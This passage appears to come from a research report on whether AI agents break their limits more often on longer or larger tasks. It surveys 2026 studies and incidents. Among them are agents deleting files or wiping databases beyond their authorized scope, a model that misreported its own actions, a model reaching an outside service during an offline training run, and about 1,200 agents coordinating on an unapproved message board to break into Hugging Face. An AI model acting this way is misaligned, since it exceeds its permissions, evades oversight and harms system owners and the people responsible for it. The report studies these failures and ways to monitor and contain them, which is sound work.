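The researchers measured violations at each request, so these rising rates can't come simply from a longer run having more chances to fail. The experiment separates the effect of session length from difficulty, but not from pressure, because the agents kept meeting new comments and arguments against the rule piled up. Without the comments, violations mostly stayed low. Where they did rise, a second check for deliberate violations found none, which suggests that the agents were failing to carry out the rule rather than choosing to ignore it.

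Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, found that prohibitions weaken sooner than requirements. In 4,416 trials, 12 models investigated an imaginary computer failure for 5 to 25 turns under eight formatting rules. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of answers at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it included a required incident number every time. Three of the four models that Gamage examined rule by rule showed this pattern, while the fourth, Gemma 4 31B, broke almost no rules at any length.

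This matters for bounded tasks because many limits on agents are prohibitions, such as "don't email customers". A supervisor who checks only that a report contains the required sections could miss when the agent stops following those prohibitions.

Gamage also tested the effect of tool access separately from length. Some trials added descriptions of 20 extra tools, which raised the model's average context at turn 5 from about 2,600 to 12,600 tokens. Failures rose with the number of tokens, but the number of turns made no detectable difference once Gamage accounted for tokens. In the two models that also received neutral descriptions of similar length, the subject matter of the extra tools explained 62% to 100% of the added failures. Connecting an agent to more tools can therefore make it follow its rules less reliably, even if the job stays the same length.

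Compliance returned when the rules were repeated partway through. However, a ban on bullet points is a weak substitute for a ban on leaking passwords, because a model's safety training may reinforce the password ban. Gamage expects both bans to weaken in the same way but hasn't tested this.

In both experiments, a new user message arrived at each turn, so the agents did many small tasks with a shared history rather than one large task. A firm can avoid some of the effects of a long history by starting each small task in a fresh session. It can't do that partway through an eight-hour task without splitting the task, but its software could repeat the rules periodically.

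### Whether errors become less consistent

An agent that goes wrong in the same way every time might be pursuing the wrong goal, while one whose errors vary is just unreliable. To tell these apart, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, generally ran models at least 30 times on each question. They divided the error into *bias*, which repeats, and *variance*, which changes from run to run, and they call variance's share of the error *error-incoherence*.

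Take an invented coding job with four automatic tests. One agent fails the same test on every run. Another fails one test per run, chosen at random, so it passes each test 75% of the time. Both have an average error of 0.25, but they divide differently:

| Agent | Bias squared | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same test | 0.25 | 0 | 0% |
| Fails a random test | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 75% |

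Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, safety questions and coding jobs. Errors were more incoherent on questions that made the models reason longer or take more actions. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers took each model's runs on the same question, split them at the median length, and compared the two halves. The longer runs were clearly more incoherent but about as accurate as the shorter ones.

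This comparison holds difficulty, tools and model fixed, but it doesn't prove that length causes incoherence. An agent that makes an odd mistake early may need more actions to deal with it, in which case the mistake causes the length. When the researchers raised the models' reasoning budgets, a setting that developers provide, incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. They think larger budgets may give models more chances to notice and correct mistakes.

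If the pattern holds, failures on long tasks should look more like accidents than like the persistent pursuit of an unintended target that Soares describes. Buyers can reduce such errors by running a job several times and combining the answers, which divides the variance by roughly the number of runs. This works for a calculation but not for a payment, which can't be made several times and averaged. An erratic agent can also break a limit by accident, and Hägele and colleagues measured wrong answers, not unauthorized actions.

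### Actions beyond the instructions

In *ScopeBench*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) counted unauthorized actions directly. They gave eight models 30 jobs testing the security of mock websites, each with written limits on what the agent could do. No job could be finished within its limits, so the right response was to stop. The researchers also ran each job without limits to see whether the model could do it.

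| Model | Finished the job when it had no limits | Crossed the limits when it had them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 66% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 68% | 57% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% | 45% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44% | 39% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12% | 13% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12% | 24% |

Opus 4.8 was more capable than Sonnet 4.6 and crossed the limits less than half as often, so greater capability doesn't have to mean more violations. The weakest models may look safe partly because they seldom got close to the forbidden part of a system. The estimates are rough, since the true rate for Opus 4.8 could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 43% and the automated judge that identified many of the violations tended to flag too many.

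Every run had the same cap of 100 tool calls, so the results don't show whether longer runs cross the limits more often. In 331 of the 558 runs that crossed the limits (about 59%), the agent never submitted the answer that would have proved it, so a reviewer who read only the final result would have missed the violation.

Caldwell and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for jobs that also have a permitted solution. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) compared the same ordinary coding jobs with and without a statement of what Claude Code was authorized to do. Claude Code took unrequested actions, such as deleting unrelated files, in 17.1% of runs without the statement and 0.0% of runs with it. Qu and colleagues suspect that the statement makes a test too easy, because the agent can follow its text without working out the limits itself.

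*SNARE* (2026) reports a similar rate. Across 20 combinations of agent and model, agents took unauthorized extra actions on 19.5% of harmless coding jobs. The scenarios were built to provoke this behaviour, so the rate in everyday work is probably lower.

If people tend to leave limits out of large requests, larger tasks would lead to more unauthorized actions even if length itself had no effect. Stating the limits would then prevent many of these actions. The style seems to matter less, since Caldwell and colleagues found no consistent difference between a casual note and a formal list of rules.

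### Models trained to keep going

Task length and model capability rose together in OpenAI's use of its models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model took unwanted actions that the company's existing tests hadn't caught, and OpenAI paused access. It often kept trying when it met an obstacle, whereas earlier models had tended to stop and return to the user.

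This suggests that persistence, which makes a model useful for long tasks, also makes it more likely to exceed its limits. The evidence doesn't show that a given model gets worse as its tasks get longer. On that question, OpenAI says only that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and it published no rates.

In the same account, OpenAI also reports that training the model to remember instructions helped it follow them for longer. The company added monitoring that follows a whole run instead of judging each action separately, and that can pause the work and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. These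 findings are all OpenAI's assessment of its own model.

A similar trade-off appeared in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model was less likely to give up on hard tasks but didn't meet the company's standard for staying within its authorized scope. It also didn't always report its actions accurately, which makes a check at the end of a long task less useful.

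Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* covers a separate incident on September 20, when a different model reached an outside service during a training run that was supposed to stay offline. Monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the company didn't stop the run until about two and a half hours later. People can therefore take much longer to step in than monitoring takes to alert them.

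### Many agents at once

In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organization Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated for several days on an unapproved shared message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, each in a separate working environment, according to Greenblatt's summary (2026).

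Adding agents can weaken limits even if no agent's task gets larger. Suppose each agent independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way past a limit. A single agent almost certainly won't find one, but there is a 70% chance that at least one of 1,200 agents will. If the agents share a message board, all 1,200 can then use the method, whereas without communication only the one or two that found it could.

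The Hugging Face incident doesn't separate the effects of number and length, because the agents' joint effort also lasted days. But the earlier concern about shared memory and communication seems to apply more directly here than the one about long plans. Limits on each agent's time and budget wouldn't have restricted communication through the message board. A firm that runs many small tasks side by side therefore needs to limit what the agents can pass to one another, even if a person specifies every task.

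### How far this applies to buyers

None of OpenAI's incidents took place in a customer's deployment. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the agents in that attack as models the company was testing. The other incidents involved limited internal use, a training run and a model that never reached the public.

Buyers' agents probably break their limits less often than these cases suggest. The models that caused the trouble were experimental, and OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the company sets a particularly high bar for releases to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Many companies also keep runs short, as Pan and colleagues found, and coding agents ask for clarification more often on complex jobs.

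On the other hand, AI developers watch their experimental models closely, while an ordinary buyer may have nobody reviewing what an agent did. Violations that leave the final result intact could go unnoticed. *SNARE* cites recent cases in which agents in real use deleted records or wiped databases, so the problem isn't confined to tests. We can't calculate a failure rate from those cases because nobody knows how many comparable tasks went well.

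The experiments have a similar weakness. Agents on ScopeBench may recognize that they are in a test, and Caldwell and colleagues can't tell whether that would make the agents more or less careful. Most of the other tests used small simulations, planted arguments or rules that nobody would need at work. OpenAI acknowledges that test conditions never perfectly match actual use.

Even for the Hugging Face incident, outsiders can't yet say how unusual the behaviour was. The Decoder reports that METR says independent researchers would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts and search the training data to find out how often similar incidents had occurred. The equivalent for buyers' deployments would be complete records of what agents did on short and long tasks, including those where nothing went wrong.
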